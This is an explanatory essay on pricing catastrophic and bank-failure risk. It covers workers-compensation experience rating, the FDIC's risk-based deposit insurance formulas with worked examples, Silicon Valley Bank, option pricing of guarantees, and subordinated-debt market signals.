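Experience rating limits how much a disaster can raise a firm's premiums. *NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance* (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024) counts an accident that injures several people only up to a fixed total, and limits its primary part to twice the split point. If that total were $500,000, an explosion would cost the firm in NCCI's example about $112,000 in extra premiums over three years, whether it killed three people or thirty. The manual also excludes black lung claims from coal miners. Most other diseases that take decades to appear would do so after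 the three-year window in which the firm caused them had closed.

These limits make sense for an insurer predicting next year's ordinary claims. *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?*, from Oregon's state-chartered insurer SAIF, explains that very large claims are generally not expected to predict future losses. NCCI has since lowered the limit on single claims in every state where it sets one, basing it on the 95th percentile of lost-time claims. According to Gallagher's *Upcoming Workers Compensation Updates*, the change was due to reach 36 states between November 2023 and August 2024. The whole class pays for disaster costs above the limits through its rates. An employer that spent a million dollars making an explosion less likely would get almost none of it back through its mod.

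Experience rating might still work for catastrophes if firms with few small injuries also had few explosions. The best-known evidence against relying on that is the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP had been reducing its personal injury rates, which mostly track accidents like falls and cuts. Keeping flammable liquids contained is a separate problem, called process safety, that depends on maintenance, alarms and how operators run the equipment.

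The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*). An insurer that based BP's premium on its injury record would have made the same mistake and given the company a discount.

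BP could pay damages for the Texas City accident. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that it had set aside $1.6 billion to compensate victims, so it had a great deal to lose. But liability relies on the firm's own view of its risk, and BP's managers were tracking the wrong measure. The newspaper also reported that the Chemical Safety Board had concluded BP knew about safety lapses at Texas City for years, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

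A premium for catastrophic risk has to be based on factors such as the age and construction of a fuel tank or the failure rates of a plant's valves and alarms, rather than on past accidents. Similarly, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP's senior executives use new indicators to measure safety and set up a better system for reporting incidents.

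## Deposit insurance premiums based on bank risk

A single bank fails too rarely for an insurer to learn much from its own record. But there are thousands of banks, many have failed, and all of them file detailed accounts every quarter. An insurer can therefore study the accounts that failed banks filed a few years before failing, and charge more to banks whose accounts look similar now. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that repays depositors when an American bank fails, has charged banks according to risk since 1993.

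### Why a flat premium rewards risk

Suppose a bank's owners put in $5 million, take $95 million in insured deposits that pay no interest, and lend out the $100 million. Safe loans would bring back $102 million for certain, leaving the owners $7 million. Risky loans would bring back either $116 million or $84 million, with equal chances. The risky loans are worse investments because they return only $100 million on average. But the owners would get $21 million if the loans went well and nothing if they went badly, an average of $10.5 million. The insurer would lose $11 million half the time.

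Without insurance, depositors would refuse to fund the risky loans or would demand more interest. Insured depositors have no reason to check. Under a flat premium, the owners still come out $3.5 million ahead with the risky loans. If the insurer charged the risky bank an extra $5.5 million in advance, which is the insurer's expected loss, the owners would choose the safe loans. Any extra charge above $3.5 million would be enough. (The guarantee behaves like a financial option, and the next section prices it as one.)

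Insured banks seem to take more risk, though not everywhere. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024) cites research that found this among American savings institutions in the early 1900s and among Bolivian banks, which made more subprime loans after the country introduced deposit insurance. It also cites studies of Canadian banks in the 1960s and of credit unions that found no such effect.

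### From one price to nine, and then to zero

Until the 1990s every American bank paid the same rate. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many mortgage lenders known as thrifts failed, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which required premiums to depend on risk. The FDIC began charging risk-based premiums in January 1993.

It sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and by the judgment of bank examiners. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and also give it an overall, or composite, rating. The table gives the 1993 rate for each group, followed by the rate that most commercial banks faced from January 1996. Both are in basis points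 of domestic deposits, so 23 means 23 cents a year per $100.

| Capital | Examiners see a sound bank | Examiners see weaknesses | Examiners see a substantial chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23, then 0 | 26, then 3 | 29, then 17 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26, then 3 | 29, then 10 | 30, then 24 |
| Undercapitalized | 29, then 10 | 30, then 24 | 31, then 27 |

Under the 1993 rates, the worst bank in the country paid only about a third more than the best. The gap was much wider under the 1996 rates, but the best group paid nothing, and at the end of 1995 that group included 93.5 percent of the members of the Bank Insurance Fund, which covered most commercial banks.

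The rates fell because the Bank Insurance Fund was full. The 1991 law required the FDIC to charge banks until the fund held 1.25 percent of insured deposits. Bank profits recovered quickly, the fund reached that target in May 1995, and the FDIC then had to cut premiums. Most thrifts belonged to a separate fund that took longer to fill, and they moved to the lower rates in January 1997. For about a decade, until the reforms of 2005 to 2007, most banks paid no premium.

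A zero premium is actuarially fair only for a bank that can't fail. It also leaves the fund with little money when a crisis comes. The FDIC later calculated that the fund would have needed about 2 percent of insured deposits or more just before both the 1980s and 2008 crises to stay solvent from 1950 to 2010 without sharp changes in premium rates.

Congress passed a reform law in 2005, the two funds merged in 2006, and in 2007 the FDIC put small banks into four risk categories. Most of them were in the best category, so the FDIC used financial ratios to set different rates within it. It wanted to base these rates on each bank's chance of failing, but few banks had failed between the early 1990s and 2006. It instead predicted the chance that examiners would downgrade a healthy bank to 3 or worse within a year, which was more common. The FDIC later built its present model from the many bank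 failures of the 2008 crisis.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, also changed the base for deposit insurance premiums from a bank's domestic deposits to its total assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly everything it has borrowed.

### How the FDIC sets a small bank's rate

The FDIC's *Assessments*, the rule that introduced the current method in 2016, applies to banks with less than $10 billion in assets that have had federal insurance for at least five years. The FDIC first takes eight measurements, all from accounts the bank already files or from its examiners' ratings:

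- the average of the six examiners' ratings, with capital and management counting 25 percent each, asset quality 20 percent, and earnings, liquidity and market risk 10 percent each
- the leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of assets
- income before taxes as a share of assets
- loans that have stopped performing, as a share of assets
- foreclosed property and other real estate the bank has had to take over, as a share of assets
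- brokered deposits, which a bank buys through middlemen, to the extent that they exceed 10 percent of assets
- growth in assets over the past year, if it exceeds 10 percent
- the loan mix index, which measures how much the bank lends in categories with a history of heavy losses

To get the loan mix index, the FDIC multiplies each type of loan's share of the bank's assets by the rate at which small banks have written off that type, and adds the results. If 20 percent of a bank's assets were in a type of loan with a 4 percent write-off rate, that type would contribute 80 points. The write-off rates cover 2001 to 2014, but the FDIC weights each year by the number of banks that failed in it, so the rates mostly reflect the 2008 financial crisis. This makes sense because the FDIC loses most of its money in crises.

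The FDIC chose these measurements because each one helps a statistical model predict whether a bank will fail within three years. It estimated the model from banks' financial reports and examiners' ratings going back to 1985 and from failures between 1986 and 2014. It also tested the new system by projecting, for each year from 2006 to 2011, which banks would fail in the next three years, using only data available at the end of that year.

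The FDIC received 484 comment letters on its first draft, and most objected to how it treated reciprocal deposits, which banks swap with one another through a network. The FDIC changed the draft so that these deposits don't count against healthy banks. Some banks wanted to pay more only if they had both rapid growth and many brokered deposits. The FDIC refused, because it found in a test that counting the two separately better identified the banks that failed after 2006.

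The FDIC calculates a bank's rate by multiplying each measurement by a fixed weight and adding the results to a starting amount that is the same for every bank. It then applies a maximum rate to banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 and a minimum rate to banks rated 3, 4 or 5, regardless of their ratios.

This example uses two invented banks, each with an assessment base of $1 billion. The weights are also invented, using round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic and to give results within the 5 to 32 basis points that small banks actually face.

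| Measurement | Weight | Safe bank | Effect on rate | Weak bank | Effect on rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | | | 9.0 | | 9.0 |
| Average examiners' rating | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Leverage ratio (%) | −1.25 | 10 | −12.5 | 5 | −6.25 |
| Income before taxes (% of assets) | −0.75 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Nonperforming loans (%) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Foreclosed property (%) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
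| Brokered deposits above 10% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Growth above 10% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Loan mix index | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 | 150 | 12.0 |
| Total (basis points) | | | 3.7 | | 30.3 |

The safe bank's total is below the minimum, so it pays 5 basis points, or $500,000 a year. The weak bank pays 30.3 basis points, or about $3 million. Suppose the ceiling for banks rated 1 or 2 is 18 basis points. If the weak bank still had a rating of 2 because examiners last visited before its troubles began, it would pay only $1.8 million. A bank may also qualify for a discount if it has issued long-term unsecured debt.

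If a failed bank costs the FDIC a quarter of the bank's assets, a rate of 5 basis points is fair for a bank with a 1 in 500 chance of failing each year, and 30.3 is fair for a chance of about 1 in 80. A bank that is losing money and has a twentieth of its loans and other assets in default may well be more likely to fail than that. If its chance were 1 in 20, the fair rate would be 125 basis points, about four times the maximum. The schedule charges riskier banks more, but it probably undercharges the riskiest ones.

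The reward for becoming safer is also modest. Under these weights, if the weak bank raised $30 million of new capital, its leverage ratio would go from 5 to 8 percent and its premium would fall by $375,000 a year, or 1.25 percent of the new capital. The safe bank would save nothing by adding capital because it already pays the minimum. The whole schedule spans only 27 basis points, or $2.7 million a year for a bank of this size, so premiums alone can deter only gambles worth less than that to the owners, and capital rules and examiners have to deter the bigger ones.

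The FDIC scores banks with more than $10 billion in assets differently. Its scorecard combines the examiners' ratings with measures of how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets and a loss of funding, and adjusts the result for how much the bank's failure would cost the FDIC. Staff can then move the score up or down to account for things the measures leave out. The lowest and highest rates are the same as for small banks.

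### Do banks respond to the price?

Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, studied the six quarters from July 1995 to December 1996, when commercial banks had moved to the lower rates and most thrifts had not. A thrift and a bank with the same capital and ratings paid different premiums, typically 23 basis points for the thrift and 4, later 0, for the bank. This comparison is unusually good because banks that pay different premiums normally differ in risk too. In most tests, he compared 565 members of the thrifts' fund with 539 similar members of the banks' fund.

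He first found that the higher premium cost the thrifts money even after they had done what they could to avoid it. Their return on assets fell by about 16.5 basis points relative to the banks, a fifth of what they had been earning. He then looked at banks that all paid 23 basis points and found no sign, on average, that those with less capital or worse ratings earned more. If taking risks brings in little extra profit, even a small premium for risk should discourage it. These are averages, though, and insurers worry about the unusual bank that expects to profit from a gamble.

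Shoukry's most direct test uses the steeper 1996 schedule shown in the table above. Around the time of the change, banks outside the best group were more likely than comparable thrifts to move to a better group, and banks in the best group were less likely to drop out of it. In most other quarters, banks and thrifts behaved alike. He concludes that banks respond to the price of risk by becoming safer.

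The direction of the effect is probably right, but the steeper schedule may not have caused all of it. Shoukry plots the coefficients without saying how many more banks improved. Banks in the best group most often slipped because examiners found weaknesses, and the penalty for that was 3 basis points under both schedules. Only bigger falls became more expensive. The banks had also just received a large cut in their premiums, and a bank that earns more can build up capital and move to a better group without changing its behavior. Some of the effect also appeared before the rates changed. He attributes this to banks seeing the cut coming and having to start early because examiners visit only about once a year.

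The study is more convincing about how thrifts avoided the premium. They reduced deposits by about 1.2 percentage points of their liabilities and borrowed instead from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders, because the FDIC charged nothing on those loans. They also tried to earn back what the premium cost them. Relative to similar banks, their lending grew 1.5 percentage points faster a year and their securities holdings grew 8.9 points slower. The premium was meant to make thrifts safer, but this shift left them with less they could sell quickly in an emergency.

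Some institutions used a loophole in the rules, under which a bank with deposits in both funds could sell some of them and reduce its thrift-fund deposits by more than the buyer's increased. In 1995 Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint. Home Savings' deposits in the thrift fund fell by about $7 billion over the year, while Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion. At the lowest thrift rate, a $7 billion reduction would save about $16 million a year. TCF, a thrift company, applied for a bank charter to escape the premiums. Its chief executive complained that it paid $10 million to $12 million a year on $5 billion of deposits while Bank of America paid $2,000 on around $200 billion.

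Later research has found similar behavior. Shoukry reports that Kim and Rezende (2020) used a kink in the premium schedule to show that higher premiums lead banks to hold smaller reserves and lend more to other banks. Dodd-Frank widened the base on which premiums are charged, which closed off the thrifts' main way of avoiding them, because thrifts now pay as much in premiums on money borrowed from a Federal Home Loan Bank as on deposits. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) found that banks shifted back toward deposits after the change.

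It is less clear whether premiums reduce lending overall. The thrifts lent more when they paid more, but only relative to banks whose costs had just fallen. When the FDIC raised rates in 2022, it predicted that the increase would lower banks' income by an annual average of 1.2 percent and would not meaningfully affect lending, BankBeat reported, but the agency was forecasting the effects of its own proposal.

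### What the premium missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, with about $200 billion in assets. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit and belonged to technology companies and investors who talked to one another. When the bank announced a loss on its bonds, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

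At the rates in force when Silicon Valley Bank failed, a bank of its size would have paid between $100 million and $640 million a year in premiums. It had few bad loans and healthy capital on paper, so it was probably much nearer the bottom of that range. The government chose to protect uninsured depositors there and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The FDIC estimated in 2025 that protecting them had cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering through a special assessment on other banks. Silicon Valley Bank's share was somewhat smaller, but the whole sum is a rough guide. The lowest premium would have covered the expected loss if the chance of such a loss was about 1 in 170 a year, and the highest if it was about 1 in 26.

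The calculation barely accounted for the two risks that destroyed the bank, losses on unsold bonds and uninsured deposits. The scorecard used the regulatory definition of capital, which left out most losses on bonds that the bank had not yet sold. Its measure of stable funding counted ordinary checking balances as stable even if they were far above the insured limit. The small-bank formula's seven financial measures also omit uninsured deposits and such bond losses. Its loan mix index considers only loans, so a bank full of long-term Treasury bonds looks very safe.

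Examiners can mark a bank down for poor liquidity or for exposure to interest rates, but each of those ratings makes up only a tenth of the average. In the worked example, if examiners had downgraded both from 2 to 4, the rate would have risen by 0.6 basis points.

A model estimated from past failures will tend to miss the risk that banks lose money on long-term assets when interest rates rise. Most of the banks that failed between 1986 and 2014 had made bad loans, so the model mainly detects bad loans. Banks also lost money on long-term assets when rates rose around 1980, but the data begin later.

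### Do rates follow risk or the fund's balance?

Deposit insurance premiums depend on both a bank's risk and the insurance fund's need for revenue, as the law requires. The law defines a risk-based system as one that takes account of a bank's probability of causing a loss, the likely size of that loss, and "the revenue needs" of the fund. In practice, the general level of rates depends on how full the fund is, and the differences between banks depend on risk.

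Deposit insurance rates can change without any change in a bank's risk. In 2011 the FDIC adopted a schedule under which rates would fall automatically once the fund reached 1.15 percent of insured deposits, and again at 2 percent and 2.5 percent. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) added 2 basis points to the initial rates because the agency feared that the fund would not reach its legal minimum of 1.35 percent by the September 2028 deadline. The fund had passed that minimum by June 2025, when it held $145.3 billion, or 1.36 percent, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025).

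On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed to reverse most of the increase. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026) reports that initial rates would fall by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. The threshold between small and large would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion, which would move 76 banks from the scorecard to the small-bank formula. Large banks could also earn a discount of up to 1 basis point for preparing information that would help the FDIC sell them if they failed. The FDIC expects banks to pay $4 billion less a year in total. Its chairman, Travis Hill, justified the cuts by pointing to the fund's recovery.

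The comment period closed on August 31, according to Orrick (2026). The FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final rule as of early October 2026, so the existing rates still apply.

Premium rates for small banks would go from a range of 5–32 basis points to 3–30. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that the annual bill for established banks with less than $10 billion in assets would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. The gap between the safest and the riskiest bank would stay at 27 basis points, so a bank would gain as much as before from becoming safer. But each extra dollar a bank borrowed to grow would cost less to insure, whether or not its risk had changed.

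The FDIC's target for the fund is still 2 percent, the level its historical study suggested the fund would have needed before the last two big crises. In June 2025 the fund was about $68 billion short of that. It had grown by $16.1 billion over the previous year, a pace that would close the gap in a little over four years if insured deposits stopped growing. With $4 billion a year less coming in, closing the gap would take more than five and a half years.

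## Pricing a government guarantee as an option

The FDIC learned to recognize weak banks from the many that have failed. With option theory, a regulator can price a guarantee without any record of failures, using the market value of the firm's assets and the volatility of that value.

### The guarantor has sold a put

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that a guarantee of a firm's debt is a put on the firm's assets. In the last section's example, a bank owed its depositors $95 million but had assets worth only $84 million, so the insurer lost $11 million. The insurer would have lost the same amount if it had promised to buy the assets for $95 million. If the assets had been worth more than the debt, it would have paid nothing.

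The fair premium is therefore the price of the put, and the standard formula for stock options gives it. Per dollar of guaranteed debt, for a firm that pays no dividends, the price g is:

g = N(h₂) − (V/D) × N(h₁)

with h₁ = [ln(D/V) − σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and h₂ = h₁ + σ√T

- V is the market value of the firm's assets today.
- D is the present value of the guaranteed debt, meaning the amount due at the end discounted at the interest rate on safe government bonds.
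- T is the time in years until the debt is due, or until the guarantor next examines the firm and can change the price.
- σ is the volatility of the assets, the standard deviation of their yearly return.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and N( ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in the brackets.

N(h₂) is the chance that the assets will end up worth less than the debt, calculated as if the assets grew on average at the safe interest rate. The second term is the value of the assets that the guarantor would take over in those cases.

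Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and debt due in one year with a present value of $95 million. At 5 percent volatility, h₁ is −1.0509 and h₂ is −1.0009, so the price per dollar of debt is 0.15845 − 1.05263 × 0.14666 = 0.00407, or about 41 basis points. At 10 percent volatility, the price is 0.32171 − 1.05263 × 0.28674 = 0.01988, or about 199 basis points. The bank should pay $386,000 for the year if its volatility is 5 percent and $1.89 million if it is 10 percent.

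| Asset volatility | Fair price with debt of $95 million | Fair price with debt of $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 basis points | almost 0 |
| 5% | 41 | 3 |
| 10% | 199 | 79 |

Doubling the volatility from 5 to 10 percent makes the guarantee almost five times as expensive, because the guarantor covers losses but doesn't share in gains. Even at 5 percent volatility, the price is higher than the FDIC charges any small bank.

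The "fair" price here is what a private investor would charge to bear the risk. It is usually higher than the actuarially fair price, which equals the expected payout, because banks tend to fail in bad times, when investors most dislike losing money. If the assets in the example were expected to earn 2 percentage points more than government bonds, the expected payout at 5 percent volatility would be about 18 basis points, less than half the option price.

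### Finding the volatility in share prices

Most of a bank's assets are loans that nobody trades, so an outsider can't observe V or σ. But many banks have shares that trade every day, and a share is an option too. The shareholders can keep the assets by paying off the debt, which makes their stake a call, the right to buy at a fixed price. Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, used this to work backwards from share prices. If E is the total value of the shares and σ_E is their volatility, then:

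E = V × N(−h₁) − D × N(−h₂)

σ_E = σ × N(−h₁) × V/E

An analyst can look up the value E of a bank's shares, their volatility σ_E and the bank's debt, and solve the two equations for the value V and volatility σ of its assets. Suppose the shares of a bank with $95 million of debt are worth $5.39 million and have a volatility of 79 percent. The equations have only one solution, in which the assets are worth $100 million and have a volatility of 5 percent. If the shares were worth $6.89 million and had a volatility of 104 percent, the assets would again be worth $100 million, but their volatility would be 10 percent. The riskier bank's shares are worth $1.5 million more because its guarantee is worth that much more.

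The fair price also depends on when regulators close a failing bank. Ronn and Verma assumed that regulators let it stay open until its assets fell to 97 percent of its debts. Under that assumption, the share data that gave a price of 41 basis points imply assets of only about $97 million and a fair price of about 114 basis points. *Pricing deposit insurance in the UK* (1995), a Bank of England study of eight large banks, also found that the value of the guarantee depends crucially on the point of closure.

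Estimates of this kind usually find that a few banks account for most of the risk. Marcus and Shaked, who applied the method in 1984, found that the FDIC was overcharging most banks, but that the riskiest 5 percent received almost all of the subsidy's value. In *Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks* (1996), Hovakimian and Kane estimated fair premiums for 124 American banks from 1985 to 1994. The median was 0.3 basis points, the average was 10 and the highest was 488.

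All these figures are probably too low because they assume that after a year the insurer either reprices the guarantee or makes the bank raise capital, and regulators often did neither. But a fair one-year premium rises sharply when a bank is in trouble. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* proposed smoothing the premium with longer contracts, and found that this raised the average rate because the insurer would carry more of the risk that many banks fail together.

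### When only the bank knows its risk

The method fails for a bank whose shares don't trade or whose managers know something that investors don't. The insurer could ask the bank how risky it is, but a risky bank would lie to get a lower premium. Economists often solve such problems with a menu of contracts, designed so that each customer does best by picking the one meant for it. For example, an insurer could offer a low premium only to banks that hold a lot of capital, and hope that risky banks prefer to pay a higher premium and hold less capital.

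Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) proved in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* that no such menu can charge every bank a fair price in a competitive, deregulated market unless the government subsidizes deposits. Two banks with $100 million of assets each, one with 5 percent volatility and one with 10 percent, illustrate why. Competition has removed any profit on deposits, and investors supply capital at a fair price, so neither bank minds replacing deposits with capital. The table shows what the risky bank gains from each choice, in millions of dollars.

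| What the risky bank does | Value of its guarantee | Premium | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth, with debt of 95 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Claims to be safe, with debt of 95 | 1.89 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Claims to be safe, with debt of 90 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Claims to be safe, with debt of 80 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

If the guarantee is fairly priced, a risky bank that reports its risk truthfully gains nothing. If it lies, it pays the safe bank's premium for a guarantee worth more than that, so it gains. Requiring more capital shrinks this gain but eliminates it only when the guarantee is worthless. Chan and colleagues used reported capital to sort the banks, and found that other sorting methods fail too.

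Now suppose each bank earns 1 cent a year on every dollar of deposits. A risky bank that claims to be safe and cuts its debt from $95 million to $80 million gains $40,000 but loses $150,000 of these profits, so it is better off telling the truth. A subsidy tied to deposits therefore makes fair pricing possible.

A bank can also choose its risk after it is insured, which creates a similar problem. *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy* (Craine, 1995) adapts a model from Chan and colleagues in which a bank with insured deposits picks loans that are too risky and earn less on average. The insurer expects this and charges for it, so the bank bears the full cost of its bad incentives and would do better to raise money elsewhere. So no bank in the model would take insured deposits at a fair price unless the deposits themselves were profitable.

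Chan and colleagues allow one exception, when the insurer is the least risk-averse agent in the economy. This is probably because such an insurer would accept a lower premium than private investors would, leaving banks with a gain that acts as a subsidy. A government that spreads losses over all its taxpayers might qualify, but it would have to collect the money in a banking crisis, when taxpayers can least afford it.

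### Is a fair price worth having?

In *Fair pricing of deposit insurance* (1995, published in a journal in 1998), Freixas and Rochet replied that fair pricing is possible whenever there is a real economic reason for private banks to manage deposits. In the example, that reason is the profit of 1 cent per dollar. But they argued that fair pricing is never desirable when banks know more than the insurer. In the example, the safe bank has to give up $15 million of deposits, and the profit on them, to prove that it is safe. If the insurer undercharged risky banks a little, they would have less reason to lie, and the safe bank could keep more of its deposits. Freixas and Rochet's best schedule balances this gain against the harm from "unfair competition", presumably from weak banks that the subsidy keeps in business.

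*Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System* (Freixas and Gabillon, 1996) uses Merton's formula and reaches a similar conclusion. If the regulator knows how good each bank's loans are, it should charge the fair price and needs no capital rules. If it doesn't know, the best system subsidizes the industry as a whole. Weak banks pay a high premium and face no capital requirement, while strong banks accept one in return for a lower premium. The model takes each bank's volatility as known and fixed, so it doesn't account for banks adding risk later.

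Another way to separate banks by risk is to insure some of them only in part. In the scheme Pecchenino proposes in *Risk-based Deposit Insurance* (1992), the riskiest banks buy full coverage at a high price, while safer banks pay less per dollar of coverage but leave their depositors partly exposed. *Fairly priced deposit insurance under adverse selection* (2003) derives fair premiums from the same idea. Pecchenino's scheme works only if the insurer can credibly promise to close every failed bank and pay no more than the contract says. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American government protected uninsured depositors as well.

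The simplest solution is to remove the risk. *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (Kupiec and O'Brien 1998) shows that if banks can issue shares at no extra cost, the insurer can require them to back every insured dollar with risk-free bonds and charge a premium of zero. Craine would let institutions that hold only traded securities offer insured accounts, because an insurer can see and price those assets. Private investors would fund ordinary lending. Freixas and Gabillon reject the requirement to hold safe assets because, in their model, it sacrifices profitable lending without any benefit. Kupiec and O'Brien also warn that the requirement could sacrifice profitable lending when issuing shares is expensive, which they think is likely.

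They also show how much a regulator would otherwise have to know. In their numerical example, an insurer that could value every loan would set a fair premium for each of four banks, but two of the banks could then make their shareholders richer by switching to riskier assets. The bank in the earlier example would have the same incentive. If it paid a premium based on 5 percent volatility and then moved to 10 percent, its shareholders would gain $1.5 million, more than a quarter of what their shares had been worth.

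### Did banks shift risk to the insurer?

Under the flat premium, which ended in 1993, a bank that became riskier got a more valuable guarantee at no extra charge, unless regulators or investors made it borrow less. Duan, Moreau and Sealey (1992) found that 28 of 30 large banks reduced their leverage, meaning debt as a share of assets, when their assets became more volatile. They concluded that few banks had managed to shift risk to the FDIC.

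Hovakimian and Kane noticed a flaw in this test. Analysts calculate a bank's asset volatility partly from its leverage, and for the same movement in its shares, higher leverage produces a lower volatility. Leverage and volatility can therefore seem to move in opposite directions when the bank has done nothing. Under the old method, 33 of the 124 banks appeared to reduce leverage as risk rose, but only 5 did after the correction.

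On average, the guarantee did not become more valuable as banks' assets became riskier. But for banks that had been in the most leveraged tenth of the sample in the previous quarter, each additional percentage point of asset volatility raised the fair premium by 2 to 3 basis points. This result was statistically strong under one method and weak under the other.

Hovakimian and Kane also report that about 5 percent of the banks, five of 124, increased their subsidy steadily for between four and ten years. A test at the 5 percent level would pick out about six by chance. Another version of the test found twelve, which is harder to attribute to chance.

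The study can't show that the weak banks took more risk on purpose, because a regional recession that hurt a bank's borrowers would also make its assets more volatile and its guarantee more valuable. But the sample excludes any banks that gambled and failed quickly, since banks needed at least four years of data to be included. The evidence suggests that most banks did not exploit the flat premium, and that regulators did not stop the weakest from becoming a bigger burden on the insurer. The minority matters more for pricing, because the right premium for the typical bank is close to zero.

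### Guarantees outside banking

Merton's formula suits any promise to cover a known debt of a firm whose assets have a market value, including a government guarantee of a company's loans. *A method for estimating the price of stablecoin insurance*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, applies it to stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually a dollar.

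The usual formula also assumes that the guarantor can always pay. In *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*, Episcopos splits the premium into a part that the insurance fund's own assets can back and a part that relies on outside money. For a pool that insures against industrial catastrophes, the outside part could be most of the premium, and taxpayers should receive that part if they stand behind the pool.

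A firm that can't pay for a disaster holds a put even without a guarantee, because its owners can hand over the firm and leave the victims with the rest of the loss. For the plant in the first section, which had $100 million and might do $10 billion of harm, the put is worth $9.9 million a year, the same as the charge calculated there.

But share prices would not reveal that figure. The risk costs shareholders about $100,000 a year, a tenth of one percent of the firm's value, which is too little to notice among ordinary share price movements. It would cost them the same if the accident did $1 billion of harm instead of $10 billion. The formula also assumes that asset values change gradually, but an explosion can destroy a firm suddenly.

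The problem of private information carries over. A plant owner who knows that the valves are worn has the same reason as a risky bank to choose the contract meant for safe firms. A bank can put its insured deposits into government bonds, but a $100 million company can't set aside $10 billion.

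## Reading a bank's risk from market prices

Estimating a bank's risk from its share price requires a formula, because shareholders gain from successful gambles and lose from failed ones. Subordinated debt gives a simpler signal. A failed bank repays this debt only after it repays depositors and other creditors, so the debt's holders lose most or all of their money. If the bank's gambles succeed, the holders still get only the agreed interest. The yield spread, which is the extra interest they demand over the rate on government bonds, is therefore a price for the bank's risk that no regulator has to calculate.

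### From a spread to a probability

Suppose investors lend to a bank for a year. The rate on safe government bonds is r, the spread is s, and if the bank fails they recover a share R of what it owes them. If they care only about their average return, they will demand a spread at which the bank's debt pays as much on average as government bonds. The chance of failure q must then be:

q = s / [(1 + r + s)(1 − R)]

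With r at 4 percent, a spread of 2 percentage points and 20 percent recovery, q is 0.02 / (1.06 × 0.8), or about 2.4 percent. But investors want a premium for bearing risk and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. If that premium were 1.2 of the 2 points, the remaining 0.8 points would cover expected losses, and the chance of failure would be about 0.9 percent.

| Spread | 20% recovery, no premium | 50% recovery, no premium | 20% recovery, premium is three fifths of the spread |
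|---|---|---|---|
| 50 basis points | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 200 basis points | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 basis points | 4.6% | 7.4% | 1.9% |

The same spread can imply default probabilities that differ by a factor of four, depending on the assumptions about recovery and the risk premium. Ranking banks by their spreads is safer than using the spreads to calculate each bank's premium, because errors in these assumptions affect most banks in a similar way.

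A deposit insurer also learns little from a spread about how much a failure would cost. Subordinated debt is usually a thin layer, so a modest loss wipes it out, and its holders lose nothing more if the loss is much larger.

### Requiring banks to keep selling it

The bank also pays the spread as a charge. In the earlier deposit insurance example, a bank's owners gained $3.5 million on average by choosing risky loans over safe ones. Suppose that $2 million of the bank's $95 million in insured deposits were subordinated debt instead. With the risky loans, the holders of that debt would lose all their money half the time, so they would demand $4 million back when the loans went well. That would cost the owners $1 million on average, leaving them $2.5 million better off with the risky loans. Removing the whole advantage would take $7 million of subordinated debt, or 7 percent of assets, while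 most proposals would require between 2 and 5 percent of assets or deposits.

The holders also have to know about the risky loans before they lend. A bank that sold ten-year debt and then switched to risky loans would keep paying the rate set when its loans were safe. Under American capital rules, debt did not count as capital if its interest rose when the bank's credit rating fell. For both reasons, many proposals would make banks sell new debt regularly and use the spread to trigger some further penalty.

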